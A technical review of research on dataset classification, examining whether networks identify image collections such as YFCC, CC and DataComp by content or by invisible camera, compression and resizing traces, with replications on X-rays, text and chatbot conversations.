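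Fifteen of the volunteers called the task difficult, and none called it easy. Nine of the researchers with computer vision experience also guessed how well a network would do. Six said 80%, two said 60% and one said 90%, so most expected roughly the result that surprised Liu and He.

The volunteers then listed the cues they had used. For YFCC, six mentioned people and three mentioned scenery. For DataComp, the most common answers were white backgrounds, single items, products, text and animated pictures. They had no clear idea of CC. Only cartoons came up more than once, and the other cues included both "animated" and "realistic". They also listed some cues for more than one collection, such as products and logos for both CC and DataComp.

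Liu and He are too strict in considering many of these cues useless. They give the example that all three collections contain pictures of people, but such pictures would still help somewhat if they were more common in one collection than in the others. A weak cue of this kind would also explain why the volunteers did only a little better than chance.

Saleknia and Sabokrou find it paradoxical that a network with 7,000 parameters beat researchers by 27 points at a task that supposedly requires understanding pictures. They take this as a hint that the network used something people can't see. That is plausible, but the network also trained on three million labelled images, many more than anyone could browse. When Liu and He trained a network on 10,000 unaltered images from each collection, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the volunteers. The number of images probably isn't the whole explanation,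 though, because randomly altering the same 30,000 images raised the score to 72.4%.

### Did the networks memorise?

The networks' high accuracy on held-out images shows that they did more than memorise. The network with 7,000 parameters could hardly have memorised much, because storing three million separate labels with three possible values each would take about 4.8 million bits, and its parameters, at 32 bits each, hold only 224,000 bits.

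Liu and He went further and asked whether training on this task behaves like training on an ordinary one, such as recognising objects. They varied two things that make memorising harder. The first was the number of training images. The second was data augmentation, which means altering the images at random during training so that the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. They used four kinds:

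- random cropping, which cuts out a different part of the image each time
- RandAug, which applies random distortions such as rotations and colour changes
- MixUp, which blends two images together
- CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another

These are the accuracies on held-out images from YCD:

| Augmentation | 10,000 images per collection | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.2% | 71.9% | 76.8% |
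| cropping | 66.1% | 74.5% | 84.2% |
| cropping and RandAug | 70.2% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| all four | 72.4% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

More training images raised accuracy in every case, and stronger augmentation raised it in almost every case. The one decline, from 85.0% to 84.7%, is within the margin of error. Object recognition networks also improve with more data and stronger augmentation. Liu and He infer that their networks were learning patterns that carry over to new images, and they call these patterns semantic.

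The first part of that inference is sound, but the word "semantic" goes beyond the evidence. Saleknia and Sabokrou offer another explanation for why more data helps, which is that it lets a network learn more accurately how image sizes are distributed in each collection. But they also found that 2,000 images were enough to reproduce CC's size distribution almost perfectly, whereas accuracy kept rising between 10,000 and a million images per collection. Their explanation could still be right if networks need many more images to learn to recognise the original size from a shrunken image, but they didn't test this.

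### The pseudo-dataset control

Liu and He's control used three pseudo-datasets from YFCC, which a network can tell apart only by memorising individual images. They varied the size of the training sets to see what pure memorising looks like.

With up to 10,000 images per set and no augmentation, the network labelled every training image correctly. With augmentation, it managed this for 1,000 images per set but not for 10,000. At 100,000 images per set, it failed with or without augmentation, and its training error did not decrease. Its accuracy on held-out images was about 33%, compared with 80.1% on the real collections when training used 100,000 images per collection and full augmentation.

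Zeng and colleagues repeated the control with YFCC images reduced to outlines or to labelled boxes around objects. Their networks also memorised up to 10,000 images per set but not 100,000, and scored 33% on held-out images.

The chance-level score on held-out images is the most important part of this control because it shows that the procedure doesn't produce high accuracy by itself, for instance by leaking information about the test labels into training. The point at which memorising fails is less informative. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on images with random labels or random pixels. They found that as the training set grows, a network can need fewer passes through it to memorise every example. Memorising more images is therefore not harder in every respect, and a failure at 100,000 images may reflect the particular network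 and length of training.

The control also can't distinguish content from low-level signatures. All three pseudo-datasets come from YFCC, so they match in cameras, compression and image size as well as in what their pictures show. A network that relied entirely on compression traces would also have scored 33% on them. It would have done well on held-out images from the real collections too, and could have improved with more training data. These tests show that the networks learned a general pattern, but not whether that pattern is content. Liu and He tried to exclude low-level signatures by blurring and otherwise corrupting the images, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that the form of the bias remains largely unclear.

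### Features learned for other purposes

Two further experiments give more direct evidence about what kind of pattern this is. Like Tommasi and colleagues' tests, both use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen network. The probe can use only what the network already extracts from an image.

In the first experiment, Liu and He used a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network that learns without labels by filling in missing parts of pictures. They trained one on ImageNet, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to name the YCD collections. The classifier scored 76.2%, although the MAE was not trained on any images from the three collections. The score was 78.4% when they trained the MAE on YCD images instead, again without dataset names. The same type of network reached 82.9% when they trained all of it to name the datasets.

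General-purpose features therefore already contain most of the information that identifies a collection. This is not strong evidence that the information is about content, because an MAE learns to reconstruct pixels, so its features probably also encode sharpness and texture.

Saleknia and Sabokrou ran a similar probe on DINOv2, which should be less sensitive to such details because it was trained to give the same output for different crops, sizes and colourings of the same picture. A linear classifier on its outputs scored 66.9% on YCD, and 48.9% when they added WIT and LAION. The YCD score is lower than the MAE probe's, as would be expected if DINOv2 had discarded some low-level signatures that an MAE retains. But the two probes also differed in network size and amount of training data, which could also explain the gap.

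A score of 66.9% is still twice the chance level. If DINOv2's outputs contained only content, this score would prove that the collections differ considerably in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou don't draw that conclusion, because they distrust any score from a classifier trained with dataset names as labels. Such a classifier can exploit even faint traces of processing that remain in the outputs.

In the second experiment, Liu and He trained networks to name datasets, froze them, and tested whether a linear classifier could use their outputs to sort ImageNet pictures into a thousand categories.

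| What the network had learned before | Accuracy on ImageNet categories |
|---|---|
| nothing (random weights) | 6.7% |
| naming YFCC, CC and DataComp | 27.7% |
| the same and WIT | 34.2% |
| the same and LAION | 34.2% |
| the same and ImageNet | 34.8% |
| filling in missing parts (MAE) | 68.0% |
| matching views of the same image (MoCo v3) | 76.7% |

Networks trained to name datasets learned features that help somewhat in recognising objects, though far less than features from methods designed for that purpose. Liu and He note that the features improved with the number of datasets. Nearly all of that improvement came from WIT. LAION added nothing, as one might expect given how similar it is to DataComp, and ImageNet's own pictures added only 0.6 points.

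The rise from 6.7% to 27.7% is the best evidence in the paper that the networks learned something about content. However, training on photographs for any task may teach a network to detect edges and textures, which could help it recognise objects. A comparison with a network trained on a purely technical task, such as estimating how strongly a file had been compressed, would show how much of the 27.7% comes from this general effect. Without that baseline, the result shows that the features are relevant to content, but not that the network used content to name the datasets.

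### Replications with X-rays and text

More recent experiments have extended the test to other kinds of data, and two of them rule out specific ways that memorising could raise the score on held-out examples. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used four large public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one from Spain. They took 100,000 images from each and converted them to the same size and JPEG compression. They also made sure no patient appeared in both the training and the test images, because a network that had memorised the shape of a patient's ribs might recognise them in a second X-ray.

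Researchers cropped chest X-rays from four collections to the lungs and covered the top corners, where hospitals' markers usually appear. A ResNet-50 still named the right collection for 99.3% of the images, against a chance level of 25%. When they gave it only thin outlines of the organs, it was right 88.6% of the time. The outlines contain none of the original shading or noise, but the program that drew them worked from the original pixels and might have made different errors on different collections. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect results on the same four collections with another network.

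Classifiers can also identify the source of written text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) applies the test to seven collections for training language models, all from Common Crawl. Their makers extracted, filtered and deduplicated the text in different ways, and these differences were enough for a classifier to tell the collections apart fairly reliably.

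In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (October 2026), Suh and Chang tested whether a classifier could tell apart seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. They removed duplicates within and between the collections so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a memorised conversation. They also hid the chatbots' replies and deleted tell-tale markers, such as the placeholders that one collection uses for people's names. A linear classifier on the outputs of a frozen language model named the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. By Pinelis's inequality, the average TV between these collections is at least 0.45.

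As with the images, accuracy rose with the amount of training data, from 65.3% with 400 conversations from each of three collections to 72.5% with 40,000. Suh and Chang also interpret this as a sign of learning rather than memorising. Some obvious explanations were easier to check than with images. Classifying the same three collections by the number of messages and words in a conversation gave only 38.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 33.3%. Suh and Chang then matched conversations from pairs of collections by topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up. A new classifier scored between 74.9% and 83.2% on these pairs, only three to six points lower than without matching, so most of what separates the collections lies outside the categories that researchers normally use to describe them.

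## Which visible properties set the collections apart?

YFCC, CC and DataComp differ in what their pictures show. When Zeng and colleagues replaced each picture with a one-sentence description, a classifier still identified the right collection 63.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Other versions of the pictures, such as line drawings, gave higher scores, but these are harder to interpret because a line drawing may also carry traces of image quality.

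### One kind of information at a time

Zeng and colleagues converted every image into several versions, each of which keeps one kind of information and discards the rest. For each version, they trained a new classifier on converted images and tested it on converted held-out images. They used a text classifier for the versions that were text descriptions and ConvNeXt-Tiny for the others, with the same set-up that gave 82.0% accuracy on the original images.

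| Version of the image | What it keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | everything | 82.0% |
| shuffled squares of 16 by 16 pixels | small fragments, but not their arrangement | 80.1% to 81.2% |
| high frequencies | fine detail, without colour | 79.2% |
| object contours | outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% |
| depth map | estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| edges | places where brightness changes sharply | 71.0% |
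| low frequencies | large shapes and shading, without colour | 70.4% |
| segmentation map | the category of thing at each pixel | 69.8% |
| long caption | a paragraph of description | 66.1% |
| short caption | a sentence of description | 63.8% |
| labelled boxes | names, positions and sizes of objects | 61.9% |
| shuffled pixels | colours, but hardly any shapes | 52.2% to 58.5% |
| mean colour | one average colour | 48.5% |

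These versions keep some of the same information, so their scores can't be added up or read as shares of the 82.0%. Zeng and colleagues also tested some versions in pairs. Adding shuffled pixels to labelled boxes raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.9%, but adding labelled boxes to contours left it at 73.1%. The contours may already show most of what the boxes contain, or a stronger cue may be masking the effect of a weaker one.

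A low score doesn't always mean that the information is missing. In one test, Zeng and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same fixed order. The shuffle is reversible, so no information was lost, but accuracy fell to 58.5% because ConvNeXt relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. In another test, they used a new random order for each image, which leaves only the colours. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 52.2%, while an older network, ResNet-34, scored 60.8%. The accuracies in the table are therefore lower bounds on how much the collections differ in each respect. The choice of network mattered less for the other versions, where four networks differed by about five points at most.

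### Captions

The captions are the cleanest evidence that the collections differ in content, because the text classifier has no access to the pixels. LLaVA 1.5, an image-captioning model, generated a short and a long caption for every image. Zeng and colleagues did not use the alt-text that came with CC and DataComp, so the classifier couldn't recognise a collection by the way web authors write. Two other text classifiers scored within half a point of the first.

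By Pinelis's inequality, 66.1% accuracy implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.49 between the collections' captions. If the captions depend only on what the pictures show, the pictures' content must differ by at least as much, because captioning can't increase the distance between two collections.

That condition probably holds well enough. LLaVA works from pixels, so it might describe a tiny or blurred picture more vaguely, and it might sometimes mention that a photograph is black and white. But an invisible compression trace could affect the text classifier only by changing LLaVA's wording.

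A test with far fewer examples supports this reading. Zeng and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o 120 long captions from each collection and asked it to identify which collection new captions came from. They labeled the collections "distribution 1", "2" and "3" so that the model couldn't use prior knowledge of them. GPT-4o classified 52.9% of 480 captions correctly, with a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 points. With so few examples to learn from, it probably relied on broad themes rather than faint regularities in LLaVA's wording.

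If anything, captions understate differences in content, because they leave so much out. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) scored how well generated captions agree with existing labels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Captions from another model, BLIP-2, scored 0.64 for objects and 0.66 for actions, but only 0.37 for backgrounds and 0.24 for emotions. Backgrounds can differ a great deal between collections. Choi and Lim report that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. A caption that mentions only the turtle would leave out the setting.

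### Maps, outlines and depth

Labelled boxes and segmentation maps also record what is in a picture. A detector made the boxes by drawing a rectangle around each object it found and giving it one of 1,203 names. Another network made the maps by assigning every pixel to one of 150 categories, such as wall, building or sky. The maps scored higher than the boxes, at 69.8% against 61.9%, possibly because they include the background and the shapes of objects.

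The next three versions show form without labelling the objects. The Canny edge detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces the outlines of whole objects and leaves out most of the texture inside them. Depth-Anything-V2 estimates how far away each point is and shows the distance as a shade of grey. All three scored higher than the captions, the boxes and the segmentation maps, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that object shapes and spatial layout vary significantly between the collections.

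This is plausible, since an outline drawing can show lettering or an empty background that a caption leaves out. But each of these maps is computed from the original pixels, so pixel quality can affect it. Blur removes edges, while noise and strong compression add false ones. Networks that interpret images are less sensitive to such details than an edge detector, but are still affected by them. Saleknia and Sabokrou demonstrated this with DINOv2. They used a program to raise the resolution of DataComp pictures without changing their content. A linear classifier on DINOv2's outputs could tell the new copies from the originals 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

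The order of the processing steps could also reveal the original size of some images. Zeng and colleagues shrank large images until the shorter side was 500 pixels but left smaller ones alone. They made most of the maps from these images, then resized the maps for the network. A line one pixel wide becomes two pixels wide when an edge drawing 128 pixels high is enlarged to 256, but it gets thinner and fainter when a drawing 500 pixels high is shrunk to 256, so a network could learn something about the original size from the thickness of the lines.

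Zeng and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the models that made the maps by using smaller versions of the object detector, SAM and the depth model. Accuracy changed by less than a point. The results are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but the smaller models worked from the same pixels, so their maps could contain the same traces.

### Fragments, fine detail and colour

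Shuffling pieces of each image barely lowered accuracy as long as the pieces were large enough. Zeng and colleagues cut each image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The network scored 80.1% when every image had its own random order and 81.2% when all images shared one order, so it evidently didn't depend much on the composition of a scene. It may still have used content, because a small square can show grass, part of a letter or a piece of white background. But sharpness and compression are also visible in such a square.

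Zeng and colleagues' frequency test removed the colour from each image and separated fine patterns, which repeat more than 40 times across the image, from coarser ones. A classifier given only the fine patterns reached 79.2% accuracy. These patterns include textures and sharp edges, but noise and compression are also strongest there, so the score is consistent with either explanation. The coarse patterns, which contain about as much detail as a thumbnail 80 pixels wide, gave 70.4% accuracy. This is better evidence of content, because a sharp picture and a slightly blurred one look much the same at that level, but it isn't conclusive, because shrinking a picture can leave coarser patterns too.

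ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 79.9% on pictures of histograms of oriented gradients, nearly its score on the full images. These histograms, a hand-designed descriptor introduced in 2005, record only the direction and strength of brightness changes in small cells of the image.

When each image was reduced to a single average colour, the network still classified 48.5% of them correctly. YFCC's images are much darker on average than those of the other two collections, and the network recognised them easily but often confused CC with DataComp. Resizing and ordinary compression hardly change an image's average colour, so the difference in brightness must come mainly from the subjects or from how people lit, exposed and edited the pictures. White backgrounds, for example, would make a collection brighter.

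### What each collection contains

To see which content mattered, Zeng and colleagues used recognition networks trained on other datasets to list the objects in each picture. A simple classifier given only these lists was right about 52% of the time. A simpler rule, which looks up the picture's ImageNet category and picks the collection where that category is most common, was right 50.4% of the time.

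The network trained on the original images was also more accurate on categories that come mostly from one collection. This could be because it recognised the objects, or because pictures of the same kind of object are produced and processed in similar ways, as when online shops all prepare their product photographs in the same way. Heat maps of the regions that most influenced the network highlight elephants, a table with chairs, and a pen, but they don't show whether the network used the objects' identity or their texture.

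YFCC has the most outdoor scenes and the greatest variety of objects in each picture. The objects that best predict it include traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles. Zeng and colleagues also used a program to find topics by grouping words that occur together in captions, and three of YFCC's five topics concerned the outdoors. They attribute this to YFCC's source, Flickr, where people share personal photos, landscapes and social occasions. Thomee and colleagues had earlier run detectors for 1,570 visual concepts over the whole collection. The most common was "outdoor", with about 44 million detections, compared with about 11 million for "people", according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). The figure for "people" is probably too low because Thomee and colleagues tuned their detectors so that at least 90% of detections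 would be correct, which makes them miss doubtful cases.

The preference for photographs with a recorded location may have added travel pictures to YFCC, but its effect on the overall mix seems small. Thomee and colleagues compared YFCC with 100 million random public files from Flickr and found that concepts, cameras, dates and countries differed in frequency by only 0.02% on average. An average over so many items, most of them rare, can hide a few larger differences, but it suggests that YFCC's content mainly reflects Flickr's.

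DataComp is close to the opposite. Its pictures contain the fewest kinds of object, and typical ones show a single product, a logo or a piece of text on a plain background, with few people. Web pages already contain many advertisements and graphics, and Zeng and colleagues think DataComp's filters strengthened this tendency. Selecting for similarity to ImageNet favours pictures with one main object, and selecting for high CLIP scores favours pictures with writing in them. Gadre and colleagues combined these filters because the resulting data trained a better model, which recognised 79.2% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the unfiltered pool.

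Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they could have by classifying filtered against unfiltered images from the same pool. Evidence from text gives it some support. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* reports that text collections with similar filters have similar mixes of topics. For instance, a collection filtered for educational value contains many passages on science and education.

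CC lies between the other two. It shares YFCC's lively scenes and DataComp's products and graphics, but has more interiors, clothing and formal events such as weddings. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts 12.4 million people in 4.2 million of CC's images, about a third of the collection. Those images show about three people each, compared with two in the images with people in LAION-400M, another web collection. When Changpinyo and colleagues built CC, they masked a person's name in about a quarter of the alt-texts.

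CC's text rules may explain why it has fewer product pictures than DataComp. Changpinyo and colleagues discarded any image whose alt-text lacked a noun or a determiner, such as "the" or "a". Shops often label products with only names and sizes, which would fail this rule, while a description of a scene would usually pass.

Most of these profiles rest on LLaVA's captions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 summarised the collections much as GPT-4o did, but they also worked from LLaVA's captions. VisDiff, a tool for describing how two sets of images differ, is a somewhat better check because it compares each proposed description with the images themselves. It also linked YFCC with people and outdoor activities, and DataComp with products.

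Even Saleknia and Sabokrou, who think that content plays a much smaller part in the high accuracies, found the same themes. They grouped images by their DINOv2 features without using the dataset names, then examined the images whose group matched their collection. Among these images, CLIP classified 86% of those from CC as showing people, interiors or clothing, 84% of those from DataComp as commercial or graphic, and 86% of those from YFCC as outdoor scenes or vehicles. Saleknia and Sabokrou counted only the images that fitted their group and chose the themes after looking at a sample of them, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole. The agreement is still useful because it comes from critics who used a different method.

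### What these profiles miss

The measured mix of content in a collection depends on the program used to measure it. *MONET* (2026), which introduces a large new collection for training image generators, profiles its content with both an object detector limited to the categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, and CLIP with a broader list. The paper treats the CLIP profile as more reliable because it covers more of the images. Limited coverage also affects the object lists for YFCC, CC and DataComp, because a list of everyday objects has few entries for logos, diagrams and other designs. Such pictures can make up a large part of a modern collection. According to figures cited in *MONET*, designs account for 27.4% of the training data for Qwen-Image, an image generator, and people account for 12.9%.

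Comparing collections also can't reveal a bias they share. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to find place names in captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and beaches. The captions came from DataComp, CC and an updated version of LAION. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that indicated a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy.

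The three collections share 12 of their 15 most common countries, so a classifier would gain little from recognising where a picture was taken. However, more than half of the captions gave no location, and Basu and colleagues can't tell whether those pictures have the same geographical mix.

### Signatures in generated images

Image generators can reproduce a collection's signature in the pictures they make. For each of the three collections, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion transformer, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures like those it was trained on. They then trained a new classifier on the generated pictures, and it named the right collection for 77.6% of them. Other models trained on such pictures may pick up the signature too.

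Some of the 77.6% may come from the generators rather than the collections. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) studied an older type of generator and found that training with a different random seed was enough to leave a distinct fingerprint in all of its images. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same kind for diffusion models. Its four models had the same design and training data but different random seeds, and they differed in which inputs made them repeatedly produce nearly identical pictures. A useful control would be to train two generators on the same collection and see whether a classifier can tell their pictures apart.

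The experiments in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* avoid this problem by training the classifier only on original text. The classifier was then given passages generated by three language models, each trained on a different collection, and identified which collection was behind each passage with 89.15% accuracy. Its accuracy on original text was 89.76%, so the signature survived training almost intact. In a further test, the classifier labeled the output of a language model trained on a mix of several sources, and the shares of its labels roughly matched the known proportions of the mix. The equivalent for images would be to test a network trained only on the original collections on generated pictures.

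In their second experiment with generated pictures, Zeng and colleagues removed the differences between generators by using one ready-made text-to-image model, SDXL-Turbo, for every collection. They gave it the short captions and trained a classifier on the resulting pictures, which reached 58.1% accuracy. Because SDXL-Turbo never had access to the originals, the classifier could only use differences that came through the captions. The score is a little lower than the 63.8% for the captions themselves, as one would expect if SDXL-Turbo lost some of what they described.

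Generated pictures can also be less varied than the collection behind them. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION, to generate pictures of common things in particular countries. Real pictures from LAION were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones. Most of the generated pictures looked realistic, but they covered very little of the real pictures' range. This could make a collection's typical pictures even more dominant in synthetic data, although Basu and colleagues did not test whether it makes the source easier to recognise.

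## What invisible traces do capture and processing leave?

Cameras and image software change a picture's pixel values in ways that people rarely notice but neural networks can detect. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) saved pictures with six slightly different compression settings. A simple classifier identified the setting from the outputs of some widely used networks more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Such traces could account for part of the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues measured on edges, outlines and fine detail.

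### The camera

A camera sensor measures brightness at millions of points, each normally behind a red, green or blue filter. The camera records only one of a pixel's three colour values at each point, so it estimates the other two from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. This makes two thirds of the colour values partly predictable from their neighbours, in a pattern that usually repeats every two pixels. The exact pattern depends on the formula the manufacturer chose.

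The sensor also adds noise, so its readings of an evenly lit wall vary slightly from point to point. A higher ISO setting, which amplifies the signal in dim light, makes this noise more visible. Some of the variation is permanent, because each point on a sensor is a little more or less sensitive than its neighbours. This pattern recurs in every photograph from that camera, and forensic examiners can use it to match a picture to an individual device.

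The camera then reduces noise, corrects the colours for the lighting, adjusts the contrast and sharpens the result. A common way to sharpen an image is to blur a copy and exaggerate the difference between the two:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred

Sharpening with α = 2 raises a pixel's value from 100 to 110 if its value in the blurred copy is 90. This leaves thin bright and dark lines along edges. Photo-sharing sites often sharpen pictures again when they resize them.

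Colour handling can also make collections differ. A colour space defines which colours the numbers in an image file stand for. Some cameras and phones use a wider colour space than sRGB, the usual standard on the web. Some programs convert such a file to sRGB, which changes its numbers, while others keep the numbers but ignore the colour space, which makes the colours look duller. The same photograph could therefore enter two collections with slightly different colours.

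### JPEG compression

Most cameras and many websites store photographs as JPEG files. The format saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, in the following steps:

1. The software converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values.
2. It may then store colour more coarsely than brightness, which is called colour subsampling. The setting 4:2:0 keeps one pair of colour values for every square of 2 by 2 pixels, while 4:4:4 keeps them all.
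3. It divides the brightness values, and each set of colour values, into blocks of 8 by 8.
4. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. One number gives the strength of each pattern.
5. It divides each of these numbers by the matching entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number.
6. It packs the whole numbers into a file without losing anything further.

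Apart from colour subsampling, nearly all the loss comes from the rounding in step 5. The table has larger entries for fine patterns, and the quality setting scales the table up or down. In common JPEG software, the entry for the finest brightness pattern is 10 at quality 95 and 50 at quality 75. Suppose this pattern has a strength of 23 in one block. At quality 95, the software divides 23 by 10 and rounds to 2, so the pattern has a strength of 20 when someone opens the file. At quality 75, it divides 23 by 50 and rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears.

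The strengths in an opened JPEG file therefore cluster at multiples of the table's entries, so an analyst can work out the table. Many camera makers and programs use their own tables. Because the software rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks are slightly mismatched where they meet, leaving a faint grid with lines every 8 pixels. If a website compresses the picture again, traces of both compressions can remain.

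### Resizing

Software resizes an image by calculating each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones, a process called interpolation. When enlarging an image, the bilinear method uses the nearest four pixels, the bicubic method uses 16, and the Lanczos method usually uses 36. The methods differ slightly in how crisp they leave the edges.

An image may contain finer detail than a smaller pixel grid can hold. Good software smooths this detail away before shrinking the image. Without smoothing, the shrunken image shows aliasing, in which the fine detail reappears as coarser patterns that were never in the scene, such as wavy bands across a striped shirt.

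Resizing every image to the same dimensions leaves traces of the original sizes. Suppose a network needs images 224 pixels wide, and we resize one that was 100 pixels wide and another that was 640. The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates between light and dark, so each repeat takes two pixels. A row of 100 pixels can therefore hold up to 50 repeats, and a row of 224 can hold up to 112. Enlarging the smaller image adds pixels but no new detail, so it still contains almost nothing finer than 50 repeats, about 45% of the new limit. Shrinking the larger image, which could hold up to 320 repeats, removes everything finer than 112 but can leave detail across the whole range below.

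The gap is greater in two dimensions. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has a fifth as many pixels as one of 224 by 224, so enlarging it to that size leaves about four fifths of the new image's capacity for detail almost empty. A convolutional network can detect this with a very small filter that measures fine alternation between neighbouring pixels. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, because a blurred photograph lacks fine detail at any size, but it can still help if it is right often enough.

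Two images that both started out larger than 224 pixels can also differ in sharpness. Lens blur, demosaicing and compression weaken the finest detail in most photographs, so a picture reduced from 2,000 pixels usually looks crisper than one reduced from 300. Resizing also changes the spacing of the compression grid, from 8 pixels to 2.8 in the image that was 640 pixels wide and to 17.9 in the one that was 100. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that traces of the original size explain much of the high accuracy on web-scale collections.

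### How well processing can be recovered

Ramos and colleagues tested whether networks trained for ordinary purposes retain such traces. They used 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, and kept all of them frozen. The encoders were of three types:

- 24 vision-language encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, had learned to match images with their captions
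- 11 supervised encoders had learned to name the categories of ImageNet pictures
- 12 self-supervised encoders, including DINOv2, had learned without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, researchers processed images from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, each with a randomly chosen setting. They then trained a linear probe on each encoder's outputs to predict the setting. The paper's supplement gives the exact settings.

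| Type of processing | Settings | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 75, 85 or 95, each with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 colour | 16.7% |
| sharpening | α of 1 (none), 2 or 4 | 33.3% |
| resizing | half, original or double size | 33.3% |
| interpolation | box, bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos | 25.0% |

The best vision-language encoders recovered compression, sharpening and resizing with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Interpolation was the hardest to recover, but the best encoders still scored well above chance. One vision-language encoder based on ConvNeXt, the type of network that Liu and He used, came first in all four tests. Several supervised ConvNeXts also did well, while the self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

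These scores are easier to interpret than those from dataset classification because the researchers chose the settings at random. The settings therefore had no connection with what the pictures showed, and the probe couldn't succeed by recognising content. Each encoder's standard preparation also resized the pictures again, to a fixed size, and the traces survived.

A low score is weaker evidence, because a linear probe can miss information that another classifier would find. DINOv2 belongs to the group with the faintest traces, but Saleknia and Sabokrou used its outputs to detect artificially enlarged pictures.

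### How well the camera can be recovered

Content is harder to rule out because nobody can randomly assign a camera to a photograph that already exists. Ramos and colleagues give the example of night-time photographs, which often have high ISO values. A probe that seemed to detect the ISO setting might only be detecting darkness.

They therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings, taking at most ten per photographer per month. No photographer had photographs in both the training and test sets. They also covered the central 90% of each picture, which left the encoders almost unable to recognise ImageNet categories.

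Using only the remaining border, most of the vision-language encoders distinguished smartphones from other cameras with more than 70% accuracy (chance is 50%). Some supervised ConvNeXts also did well on the camera tests, but SigLIP and the self-supervised encoders did not. Identifying the exact camera out of 88 models was much harder, and no encoder reached 10% accuracy (chance is 1.1%).

The scores rose when the researchers left the pictures uncovered, which suggests that people use different cameras and settings for different subjects. Even the result from the borders doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor, because smartphone photographs are newer on average and have usually gone through different software.

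Camera traces also affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar. The researchers compared each uncovered photograph with the ten whose encoder outputs were closest to its own. For one large version of CLIP, 70.1% of these neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). The figure was 54.0% for DINOv2. LLaVA 1.5, which generated the captions for Zeng and colleagues' tests, processes images with that same version of CLIP, so the captions are not completely shielded from such traces.

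### Why some training methods retain more

Ramos and colleagues suspect that data augmentation is the main reason. Self-supervised training typically includes colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur, which discourage the network from encoding fine detail and exact colours. Vision-language encoders usually train on pictures with far fewer alterations.

To test this, the researchers trained a CLIP-style encoder on 15 million YFCC images, with and without these alterations. They did this once from scratch and once starting from an encoder already trained on LAION. In both cases, training with the alterations made the processing settings much harder to recover. It also tended to weaken the camera traces, but less consistently.

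Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without heavy augmentation and still retained less trace information than most vision-language encoders. The training data also matter. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that networks become more sensitive to traces that correlate more strongly with the training labels.

### When traces agree or conflict with content

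Retaining these traces would be harmless if they didn't affect an encoder's other uses. Ramos and colleagues therefore tested how well each encoder's outputs could be used to identify what a picture shows. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled pictures most similar to a new one and gives it their most common label. The classifier used ten neighbours for ImageNet and one for iNaturalist.

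They varied how the processing of the labelled pictures related to that of the new picture:

- In the baseline, all the pictures had the same processing.
- In the agreeing case, only labelled pictures from the correct category had the same processing as the new picture.
- In the conflicting case, only labelled pictures from the wrong categories had the same processing as the new picture.
- In two further cases, the labelled pictures either all had a different setting from the new picture or had randomly chosen settings.

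Accuracy rose in the agreeing case and fell in the conflicting case, by a large amount for some encoders. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised ones, mainly ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders hardly changed. In one example using a vision-language ConvNeXt, four of the ten nearest pictures were from the correct category in the baseline, eight when the compression agreed, and two when it conflicted.

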